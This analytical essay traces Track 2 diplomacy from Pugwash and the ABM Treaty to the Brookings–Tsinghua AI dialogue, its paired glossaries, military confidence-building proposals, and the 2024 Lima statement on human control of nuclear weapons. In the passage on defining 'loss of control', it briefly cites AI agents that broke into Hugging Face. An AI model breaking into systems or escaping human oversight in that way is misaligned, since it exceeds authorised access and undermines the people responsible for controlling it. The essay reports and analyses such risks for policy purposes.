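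Two Americans, the electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical. Soviet generals still planned to strike first if an American attack looked imminent, and the American reasoning was unfamiliar to them. Two Americans who met him before and after further informal talks that year said he had become more sympathetic. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), names two Soviet scientists who then helped persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

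The Soviet Union was slow to accept limits on missile defences. In November 1964 it paraded what appeared to be a new interceptor. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for a limit in a meeting with the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin. He replied that it was only natural for a country to defend its people. At a Pugwash conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits, but a military official in his delegation disagreed. Their disagreement drew the attention of Soviet leaders.

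That December the study group met for three days, and the National Security Archive has published the record. The participants included Artsimovich, Millionshchikov, Aleksandr Shchukin and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. Kissinger became national security adviser 13 months later, and Shchukin later joined the Soviet delegation at the official Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969. The talks produced the ABM Treaty, which let each country defend its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

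### What the archives and witnesses show

The two scholars who did most to document the scientists' role give it different weight. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) starts with the American physicists, economists and strategists who worked out the theory of arms control around 1960. The US government adopted their theory as the basis for negotiating with Moscow, so in Adler's account Pugwash was one of several channels. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) concludes that unofficial contacts at times played a crucial part in Soviet decisions because they brought ideas and information into a closed society.

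Adler's notes mostly cite published histories, memoirs and congressional testimony, along with some interviews. Evangelista interviewed Doty, Ruina and other participants, and worked in Russian archives. His *The paradox of state strength* (1995) cites papers showing that in February 1960 the Communist Party's Secretariat itself considered whether Soviet scientists should attend a Pugwash meeting on nuclear tests. The party evidently took Pugwash seriously, but a decision about travel doesn't show whether any senior leader changed his mind. In 1994 Evangelista said the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to notes of the conversation in Spencer's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

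The most direct documentary evidence is a draft report of September 1972 among Millionshchikov's papers, quoted in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023). According to the report, governments examined several Pugwash proposals and used them in drafting the ABM Treaty and five other agreements. The claim of influence on six agreements warrants caution, especially since Millionshchikov was describing the success of his own work. His smaller claim is more believable, that Pugwash participants could "unofficially inform those government bodies" that dealt with the same problems.

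The ABM case passes the first of the three tests for a claim of influence, because the Udaipur paper came more than five years before the official talks. It also does well on the second, because the treaty's preamble includes both of the scientists' arguments. It calls limits on ABMs "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" and says they would reduce the risk of nuclear war. But McNamara had made the first argument to Kosygin directly, so the wording cannot show which Americans the Soviet leaders were listening to. The case is weak on the third test, because the known witnesses are participants and their friends, and no Soviet leader is on record as saying that a scientist persuaded him.

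### Parity, cost and a doubtful weapon

Soviet leaders had many other reasons to sign. Adler lists several in a note: they feared the American lead in technology, wanted a treaty to confirm their new nuclear parity with the United States, hoped for better relations, and expected to save money. They also knew that missiles with several warheads were coming, which would make any defence easier to overwhelm.

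They may have had little to lose. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* weighs two possibilities and finds them about equally likely. In one, Soviet advisers had already concluded that ABMs would not work, so the leaders could trade them away cheaply whatever the scientists said. In the other, the leaders still had hopes for the technology, and needed the argument about stability to give it up. The evaluation calls the case a "big win" for Track 2 all the same. A reader pointed out that this fits poorly with even odds. The author told another reader that the talks were probably necessary for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits, but not for the treaty itself. (Stephen Clare, who wrote Founders Pledge's report in favour of Track 2, supervised the work.)

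Even odds may be too high, because in the second case American officials could have supplied the missing argument themselves. The scientists still played a smaller but useful role. By 1969 several respected Soviet scientists understood the American case and could explain it to leaders who trusted them more than they trusted McNamara. When those leaders wanted an agreement for their own reasons, a worked-out proposal was available. The scientists probably made the treaty easier to reach, and perhaps broader.

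Officials did not have to agree on the theory, and one who thought the scientists naive could still sign the ABM Treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful treaties serve several purposes at once, and that some supporters of the ABM Treaty valued it for disarmament, others for stability or advantage. The treaty's direct effect was modest, since neither country was about to build a full defence and the Soviet stock of warheads kept growing fast. It mattered more as the start of regular negotiations.

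A 1986 project left firmer evidence. American weapons laboratories had long claimed that the Soviet Union could hide small underground nuclear tests from sensors abroad. That May, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, agreed with the Soviet Academy to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. Less than two months later, American seismologists were recording data 100 kilometres from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Von Hippel, who helped to organise the workshop behind the agreement, thinks it showed the world that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own soil. He is not a neutral witness, but the presence of the instruments can be confirmed without his account. The project also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who had already stopped Soviet tests and wanted Washington to follow, though it did not.

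### American and Chinese weapons scientists

The US National Academies' Committee on International Security and Arms Control had met with a Soviet counterpart since 1981, and in the late 1980s it began similar talks with Chinese arms-control scientists. Several of these scientists worked in China's nuclear weapons programme. China had few arms-control specialists then, and the meetings helped train some.

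Their best-known product is a bilingual glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms, published in 2008. Translation had caused real trouble. The usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, also suggests intimidation, so a Chinese reader could take an American statement about deterring attack as a threat. Participants in the later AI talks have compiled glossaries too. The nuclear glossary is an easily verified achievement, but the two groups took some twenty years to publish it, and it committed neither government to anything. China's signing of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 would be a much larger result. The talks may have helped Chinese scientists accept the ban, but China was also under heavy diplomatic pressure to sign.

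In the mid-1990s the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia also began working with their Chinese counterparts. They concentrated on subjects that helped both countries, such as guarding and accounting for nuclear material and verifying a test ban, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing. In May 1999 a House of Representatives committee investigating Chinese spying, chaired by Christopher Cox, published a report that accused China of stealing design information on American warheads and described scientific visits as an opening for spies. The exchanges ended partly because of the report and partly because American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that same month, after which Beijing suspended official arms-control talks.

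Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, spent nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one of 59 charges. Prosecutors never charged him with giving secrets to China. Other American scientists, especially those of Chinese descent, learned from his case that contact with Chinese laboratories could put them at risk. The academies' talks survived, probably because participants discussed policy and needed no access to secret sites. AI researchers face the same choice between general conversation, which is fairly safe, and joint technical work, which is more useful but much easier for a suspicious politician to attack.

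### Which conditions hold for AI

Access to leaders gave scientists more influence over policy in Moscow than in Washington. Evangelista explains that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them a privileged hearing, while American scientists had to compete with other groups. Few people could reach a Soviet leader, but if he liked an idea, the state carried it out. China's political system is similar in this respect, but Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have such access and whether leaders who took their advice could overrule the security establishment. He also notes that Chinese and American scientists have had far more contact than Soviet and American scientists did. Private meetings between them are therefore less special, and a Chinese AI researcher can read American arguments online the day they appear.

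The physicists had technical credibility partly because sceptics could repeat their calculations. In the 1980s, Soviet scientists used simple physics and published descriptions of American space weapons to argue that cheap countermeasures would defeat the weapons. AI researchers can demonstrate particular failures in tests, but they have no comparable calculation of the chance that people will lose control of a more capable model. Experts disagree widely about that chance, so a minister who dislikes a warning about it can easily find a qualified scientist who rejects it.

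Persistence is also harder with a technology that changes as fast as AI. Doty's group met for about eleven years, through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, and eight years passed between the Udaipur paper and the treaty. The leading AI models of 2026 will be obsolete by 2034. An AI agreement that took eight years would have to govern conduct, such as reporting accidents, or abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, instead of particular models.

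The negotiators of 1972 could also count what they were limiting. Interceptors stood at fixed sites beside large radars, and satellites could photograph both. A frontier model, by contrast, is a set of files that its owner can copy in minutes. Data centres and chips are easier to count, but civilian and military work can run on the same ones. The American and Soviet governments owned their missiles, whereas private companies build most frontier models. A president who signs an AI agreement must therefore also make companies keep it. But a company can adopt a safety test or warn a foreign competitor of a fault without waiting for a treaty, which no missile designer could do.

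Unofficial dialogue would not have mattered without willing governments. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to limit missile defences partly because they had reached rough parity and neither expected much from these systems, which also had no civilian use. The United States and China want far more from AI, and China would be accepting limits while behind the United States. The closest equivalent to missile defence in AI is therefore some narrow use that both armed forces already distrust. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons concerned one such use, and it probably did not make either country give up a weapon it wanted.

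## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have been looking for military uses of AI that both countries might agree to limit. Their dialogue is the longest-running unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, with 14 rounds by June 2026. The two teams have published two glossaries and a set of proposals for avoiding accidents between the two armed forces.

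### Fourteen rounds

The dialogue grew out of a conference at Tsinghua in July 2019. After a session on AI, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, whether the two institutions could discuss AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave this account in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, said the founders feared an arms race. An AI system had recently beaten the best human players of Go, a board game many people had expected to be one of the hardest tasks for a machine, and the US and Chinese governments had few ways to explain to each other how they meant to use the technology. He also hoped that any norms the two leading powers worked out would spread to other countries, as he thought nuclear norms had.

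The teams met in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and online that October. They kept the talks confidential until December 2020, when their leaders, Fu and Allen, described the first three rounds in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). By then the teams had discussed which targets and training data should be off limits to AI weapons, how much human oversight such weapons need, and what part the two countries should play in making international rules.

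They agreed that AI weapons must respect two principles of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians, and proportionality forbids harm to civilians that is excessive for the military gain. They also agreed that AI weapons need "appropriate human oversight or control". The first agreement only restated law that both countries already accept, and the second left open what kind of oversight is appropriate. Fu and Allen named no target that both teams had agreed to spare. The Chinese team proposed sorting weapons into five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that people could specify how much they wanted a human to do. Fu thought a worldwide ban on weapons that choose their own human targets would be hard to achieve.

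The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest, funded the dialogue. The first public account of it, the essays by Fu and Allen, appeared in Noema, a sponsor's magazine whose editor, Gardels, co-founded the Berggruen Institute. Gardels commended the talks as part of "a partnership of rivals" in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*. Forrest has his own cause, which he sums up as "no harm to citizens". Kahl, the head of the American team, stressed Brookings' independence when he introduced Forrest at the 2025 event.

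Munich later became the usual site of the winter round, held around the time of the city's annual security conference. Nearly 40 people attended the twelfth round there on 13 and 14 February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). Over 40 came to the fourteenth, a year later. By then the agenda had grown well beyond weapons to include loss of control over AI, ways of ranking its risks, and misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). The teams met again in Geneva on 17 June 2026, during United Nations consultations on military AI, as Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Participates in International AI Conferences and Academic Exchanges in Geneva* records.

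### Who takes part

Many of the participants have held high office. Fu had been a vice foreign minister and had chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. John Allen, then president of Brookings, was a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan. Colin Kahl, who led the American team by January 2025, had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy in the Biden administration. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, two other American members, had also worked in government.

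The Chinese team has closer ties to people now in office. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists the working group behind the Chinese glossary, which included two professors at the military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels from another military university. CISS also does research for the foreign ministry and other ministries. The professors may not negotiate for anyone, but they work for the Chinese military, so the dialogue is closer to Track 1.5 than its organisers' "Track II" label suggests.

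These ties make it easy for the Chinese members to report what they hear. The American members' access depends more on who is in power. A former Biden official such as Kahl could probably get a hearing at the Pentagon more easily in 2024 than under Trump.

### Memos and games

In the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos before they met. Meserole thought the most useful ones explained how AI systems fail. If American officers believe that their Chinese counterparts don't know how unreliable military AI can be, they will expect China to deploy it quickly and feel pressure to skip their own tests. A memo showing that the Chinese understand the problem removes that reason for haste, but not others, since a government can understand a risk and still decide to take it. Meserole believes the memos helped to answer people who wanted to rush AI into the armed forces, but he didn't say whom they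 persuaded.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the American scenarios. They began with simple cases, such as the accidental use of an AI weapon, and went on to disinformation and nuclear war. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, which meant players had no reason to defend their own side. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. The two sides took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each feared most.

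Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar of cybersecurity, recalled that no player wanted events to get out of hand and that almost everyone insisted on keeping a human involved. That is encouraging, but Schneider had designed her accidents so that neither country would want them. A real crisis may begin with something one side did on purpose, and officers would then have to obey their superiors and answer to the public.

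The teams also found that they expected different things from AI. Hass noticed that the Chinese members were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence. Lu doubted that current methods would produce it, though Xiao said Chinese experts were divided. Schneider thought the more important question was when leaders would believe that an AI system was good enough to make strategic decisions for them. Even if the sceptics are right about the technology, a leader's mistaken belief that a system is good enough is dangerous.

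### Two glossaries

The teams began working on vocabulary because they could not tell whether they disagreed about policy or only used words differently. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that at the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they compared their governments' definitions of six terms without trying to agree on shared ones. In August 2024 each team published its own glossary. No common text exists, although Forrest has called the result a "common glossary". Brookings (2024) describes the two as parallel glossaries and says none of the American definitions is official or authoritative.

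At the twelfth round, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risks and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In January 2026 they added "loss of control". The Chinese text for that term is Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The table gives shortened versions of three pairs of definitions.

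| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator is able to override it | Two classes. An "unacceptable" weapon is lethal, works with no human involvement, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways people cannot predict. An "acceptable" one always remains under human control |
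| Meaningful human control | People make informed decisions, know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon that they have trained with | People confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and launching the strike |
| Loss of control | People are unable to direct or oversee the system | The system fails to pursue the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

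Suppose a Chinese drone that picks its own targets fires on an American ship while an operator on shore has a working stop button. The drone is an autonomous weapon by the American definition, but Chinese officials could truthfully say that they had used no unacceptable autonomous weapon, because the operator could have stopped it. American officials might conclude that a person had chosen to fire, and treat a machine's mistake as a deliberate attack.

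A ban based on the Chinese definition would also be very weak. The definition comes from a paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022, and a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A treaty using this definition would probably not restrict any weapon that either country wants.

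Because the two sides define "meaningful human control" differently, each could accuse the other of breaking a promise that both thought they had kept. An American commander might send out drones to destroy any radar that switches on in a certain area during the next hour. If he knows the area, the drones have passed their tests, and his crew has trained with them, he could argue that he has met the American definition. He would not meet the Chinese definition, because nobody would confirm each target before the strike. An officer who approves 40 targets an hour, looking at each for only a few seconds, would meet the Chinese definition but wouldn't know enough to meet the American one.

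The phrase has no official standing in either country. The Chinese working group says it is not an official military term, and Brookings took its definition from two American scholars. The Pentagon's rule requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders more freedom than either definition.

The difference over "loss of control" would affect what the governments report to each other. If a Chinese AI system pursues the wrong goal for a minute before its operators switch it off, it meets the first half of the Chinese definition. An American official would see an ordinary malfunction, because people could still direct the system. If the two governments agreed to report every loss of control, Beijing might send warnings that Washington considered trivial and wonder why Washington sent so few. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would clearly count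 under the Chinese definition, but under the American one lawyers could argue about whether people were unable to oversee them or had merely failed to.

Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese definition, noted that Chinese literature had no earlier one for AI. He also suggested borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group, with an AI system in place of the group. The looser test is met if the state supports the group and also organises or plans its military actions. The stricter one requires direct orders for the act in question. Under the looser test, a government could be in control of an AI system without having ordered a particular attack, which would matter a great deal to a country deciding whom to blame.

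Some American definitions set surprisingly high thresholds. Under one of them, for example, a catastrophic risk must permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. The first threshold is about 68 million people in the United States and 280 million in China, so an engineered disease that killed ten million Americans would not meet it. An official would need to know this to understand what American experts meant by calling a risk "not catastrophic".

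Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said its members wanted to find out why their definitions differ as well as how. Xiao cited the five recognised nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary in 2022 after ten years of talks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams worked faster partly because they didn't have to agree on definitions. Much of what they published was already available in government documents, but few officials would have compared the two countries' definitions, which is useful only if done before a crisis.

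### Proposals for the two armed forces

Members of both teams went beyond definitions in a joint paper, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In it, Sisson suggests how the two countries could decide which dangers to deal with first, and Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, reply to her.

Melanie Sisson, a scholar at Brookings, divides a military AI crisis into four phases. The crisis starts with a technical failure or a government's decision to use AI in a dangerous way. The AI system then acts, for example by firing a missile, and the action has effects. The injured country responds, perhaps with its own AI systems, which could also fail and make the crisis worse. Governments can try to prevent such crises or prepare to limit the harm.

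Sisson considers three ways to rank the dangers. The first is to multiply the probability of each by the harm it would do. A 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths would then rank equally with a 0.01 per cent chance of a million, since both come to an expected 100 deaths. But there is no accepted way to estimate these probabilities, and a tenfold error in either would put the wrong danger first. The second is for the governments to count the scenarios in which each kind of system might cause a crisis, though they would surely miss some. The third is to start with the systems closest to deployment, which requires them to predict how fast the technology will develop. Sisson doesn't favour any of the three. Sun prefers to begin with systems that are nearly ready and keep watch on the others, in case one advances suddenly.

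Kahl is more concerned with what the governments could actually agree to. He sees two obstacles to verification. The same hacking software can sit on civilian and military networks, and an observer cannot easily tell whether a drone or satellite contains AI at all. Inspections close enough to find out might expose military secrets. He therefore looks for "no-regrets" measures and lists eight:

- a shared list of the ways military AI can fail and the incidents it can cause
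- common definitions of dangerous actions, such as accidentally disabling another country's system
- an exchange of the principles and procedures, but not the code, that each side uses to test military AI
- advance notice of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, followed by a report on safety lessons
- standard procedures for communicating when an AI system does something unintended
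- protection of official channels against AI-generated fakes, with agreed ways to check that a message or voice is genuine
- a pledge that a human must authorise any use of weapons when the two forces meet in peacetime
- a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications

The measure against fakes looks the easiest to carry out. If someone forges a call from an American admiral during a crisis, both countries benefit if the Chinese officer who answers can detect the forgery. Foreign observers could confirm at least some of the exercises. The pledge on human authorisation is much harder to check, because observers can't tell from a missile launch whether a human authorised it.

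Sun agrees with much of this but wants to go further. He calls for some categories of military AI to be strictly off limits, while Kahl's list doesn't ban any class of weapon. Kahl wants notice of exercises, and Sun suggests joint crisis simulations, reports after operations, and notice of deployments. Military officers would probably resist telling a rival where they are about to deploy a new system.

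Sun sets a stricter standard for human control than the Chinese glossary does, although he belonged to the working group that wrote it. He complains that in many systems the human does little more than give formal approval, and he wants proof that the human has a real chance to intervene. His position is closer to the American definition than to the Chinese one, which suggests that the participants' views don't depend only on which country they represent.

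Sun also points out that the same satellites and missiles often serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which is a problem for Kahl's last proposal, though Sun doesn't present it as one. An American cyber operation against a Chinese satellite could break the nuclear pledge even if its planners only wanted to disrupt conventional units. To make the pledge work, the two governments would have to either tell each other which systems carry nuclear orders, which would reveal secrets, or leave shared systems alone, which would rule out attacks their armed forces may want to make.

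Xiao takes a more political line, describing the relationship as a security dilemma and citing American export controls, investment screening and the AI Action Plan as reasons for Chinese distrust. She argues that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward", whereas Kahl chose measures that countries could adopt without much trust. If Xiao's view prevailed in Beijing, the practical steps might have to wait until the wider relationship improved, which could take many years. But she also suggests starting with technical discussion and exchanges on less sensitive subjects, so her difference with Kahl is partly one of emphasis.

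Xiao and Sun also use "red lines" in different senses. Sun means uses of AI that both countries should give up. Xiao means sensitive areas in which cooperation is impossible, and she wants both governments to define these clearly and stop widening them. An American who heard that the Chinese team wanted red lines could take this to mean a ban on weapons, when Xiao was asking for limits on what Washington treats as a security matter. The teams could usefully add the term to their glossaries.

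### The Tsinghua report of June 2026

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains five essays based partly on the dialogue. It appeared in June 2026, a month after Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks. Xiao, Sun, Dong, Lu of Tongji University in Shanghai, and Qi Haotian of Peking University each wrote separately, so their recommendations are not a joint position of the Chinese team, let alone of the Chinese government.

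Xiao recommends more expert talks, better communication about major AI incidents, joint discussion of safety tests, and confidence-building measures for military AI and cyber operations. Sun proposes that the two countries ask Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and perhaps extend it to other strategic weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and he warns against rushing into detailed military talks. His approach leaves little immediate room for some of Kahl's proposals, though he wants experts to keep working on such questions in Track 2.

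Lu compares the two countries' routes to artificial general intelligence. In his account, the United States concentrates money and computing power on building better models, while China spreads AI through its economy and treats general ability as a kind of infrastructure. He finds advantages and risks in both approaches. His essay supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the two countries are not racing towards the same goal, but it relies mainly on published policies.

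Qi's essay is the most practical. He proposes a narrow crisis channel for the two governments to use when an AI system behaves strangely. They would use it to establish whether the problem is real, whether someone has faked it, and whether it is spreading, but not to settle who was to blame. The first message would be a short form giving the time of the incident, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about the cause, any signs of deception, and what the sender has done to contain the problem. An official could fill it in within minutes, before investigators know much. But a government behind an attack could gain time by filling it in falsely. Trump and Xi agreed in principle on an incident channel that September, but the timing alone doesn't show that Qi's essay played any part.

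Dong applies a similar idea to disinformation. If a fake video of a military clash spreads online, she wants the governments to have a few hours to consult before they respond in public. She compares this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when one message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach President John F. Kennedy in readable form. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline the next year. With AI, the problem is responding too quickly, because a fake can enrage the public long before experts have examined it.

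She also recommends labels of origin that work in both countries, and more official documents in a form that AI models can read. The labels could help trace ordinary videos, though a skilled forger would omit or remove them. Governments publish propaganda as well as reliable records, so a model that learns from official documents may repeat both.

### The participants' own verdict

In July 2026, Hass and Edelman assessed the dialogue in *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast on which Hass interviewed Edelman. Both men belong to the American team, so they were judging their own project.

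Edelman said the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The two governments distrust each other, but neither wants terrorists to use AI to make biological weapons or hackers to use it against vital services. He argued that outsiders can explore possible policies while governments keep "total deniability". Outsiders also have time that officials lack. Edelman, who once attended UN expert talks on cybersecurity, doubted that anyone in government could spend 100 hours in a dialogue or write a 50-page study of every question. He said Track 2 may produce better ideas than official talks, but didn't claim that it has better access.

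His argument about time is persuasive, and the glossaries are a good example of work busy officials would be unlikely to do. Deniability is less complete than he suggests when professors from a Chinese military university take part. An American who hears an idea from one of them will wonder whether a superior approved it, which may make the conversation more informative but also more guarded.

Hass described progress as "very jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and others that achieve a great deal, so the number of rounds does not show how successful the dialogue has been. Kahl has pointed with pride to the presidents' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Qi writes that Track 2 talks on AI have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example.

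Xiao's assessment in January 2025 was more mixed. She thought the teams had met their original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but admitted that tension between the governments had limited what they could achieve. New American sanctions made the meetings harder. The teams kept meeting anyway, which supports Edelman's view that people can talk usefully without trust between their governments. It is less clear whether governments can also make agreements without that trust, but Kahl's list offers a way to find out. If Beijing and Washington cannot agree even on how to recognise a forged message, Xiao is probably right that they need to build trust first.

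## The 2024 talks in Geneva and the statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held only one round of talks on AI during Joe Biden's presidency, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and reached no agreement. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue take pride in the Lima statement, but American officials had publicly proposed a similar commitment by June 2023.

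### One round in Geneva

The mandate for the Geneva talks came from the summit between Presidents Biden and Xi at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) had said the two might agree there to limit AI in nuclear command systems, but they agreed only to hold talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the White House promised government talks on the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese statement merely listed AI among subjects for cooperation, such as drug enforcement. In April 2024, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed to hold a first meeting, according to BusinessLive's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024).

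American officials set low expectations for the talks. *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024) reported that they planned to exchange views on technical risks and expected no joint statement. *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (CNBC Africa) quoted an official who ruled out joint research and said that policies for protecting American technology were "not up for negotiation".

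Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs's translation of the ministry's summary, he brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, so the delegations were poorly equipped to negotiate over military AI.

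According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the Americans stressed the importance of safe and trustworthy systems and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules. It also protested against American "restrictions and repression" in AI, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), but Washington had refused in advance to negotiate those policies.

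Two years later, Ryan Hass of Brookings called the effort "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", saying that the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. Hass was outside government in 2024, but the official summaries support his claim about the agenda. His charge of poor preparation is harder to check. The Americans had wanted an exchange of views and got one, but they had planned nothing that a second meeting could build on.

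In late August 2024, Wang and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, agreed to hold a second round of talks "at an appropriate time", according to Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. No second round had taken place when Biden left office in January. Much of the reason was probably that the American election was ten weeks away in August, and China had little reason to start negotiating with officials who might soon be gone. The chip controls gave China another reason to wait. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned a week after the Geneva talks that a new Trump administration might suspend them.

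### One sentence in Lima

The Lima agreement of 16 November 2024 consists of matching lines in two separate summaries. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders agreed that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), the official English report as reprinted by China's Ministry of Commerce, uses the same words. This official translation is clear, but the Chinese original, by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua, is slightly ambiguous. It could also mean that the two countries should uphold a decision to have humans control the use of nuclear weapons.

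The two summaries differ more on other points. The commitment to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" and the references to addressing AI's risks and improving its safety appear only in the American one. Beijing may not have objected strongly to the sentence on military AI, since a Chinese diplomat used almost the same words in 2026. But American officials who want to hold China to what it published in 2024 can cite only the sentence on nuclear weapons.

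That sentence covers one step in a longer process:

| Step | What AI might do | Within the Lima wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Judge whether sensor readings show an attack | No |
| Planning and targeting | Choose targets and recommend a response | No |
| Decision to use | Order a launch in place of a leader | Yes |
| Delivery | Steer a missile or uncrewed submarine to its target | No |

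The Lima statement's most worrying omission is early warning. Suppose an AI system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. A president who has ten minutes to respond, and remembers only that the system is right 99.9 per cent of the time, may order a launch. This would comply with the statement because a human made the decision, even if the alarm was false.

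Advance orders are another problem. A leader might set up missiles to launch automatically if an attack destroys the capital. Lawyers could argue that a human had made the decision to launch, perhaps years earlier. The summaries don't define "human control", and the differences between the two glossaries show how widely interpretations could vary.

Neither summary provides for verification, which would be very difficult. A foreign observer who saw a missile launch could not tell whether a person or a program had ordered it, and no government would let a rival inspect its launch procedures closely enough to check. The promise is believable mainly because few leaders would want software to start a nuclear war without them.

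Sullivan made modest claims for the statement when he spoke to reporters that day. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He also distinguished reducing the risk of a mistake from arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them. The governments were far apart on numbers. The Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, and nothing said in Lima would slow that growth.

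Beijing took a surprisingly long time to make a promise that required so little of it. An analyst quoted by Han in May 2024 said that Chinese policy experts supported human control but that the subject was "politically unappealing" to their leaders. Washington also had little to offer in return because, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* pointed out, the United States had already committed itself to human control of nuclear decisions. When a reporter asked what had changed in Beijing, Sullivan replied that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and now there was one, and left the reporter "to fill in the gaps."

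### Did unofficial talks prepare the ground?

Colin Kahl, who led the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said at a public Brookings event in January 2025 that the two teams had found they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches. He added that Biden and Xi had since "endorsed this principle", but he did not say that the dialogue caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the dialogue, went further and said that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

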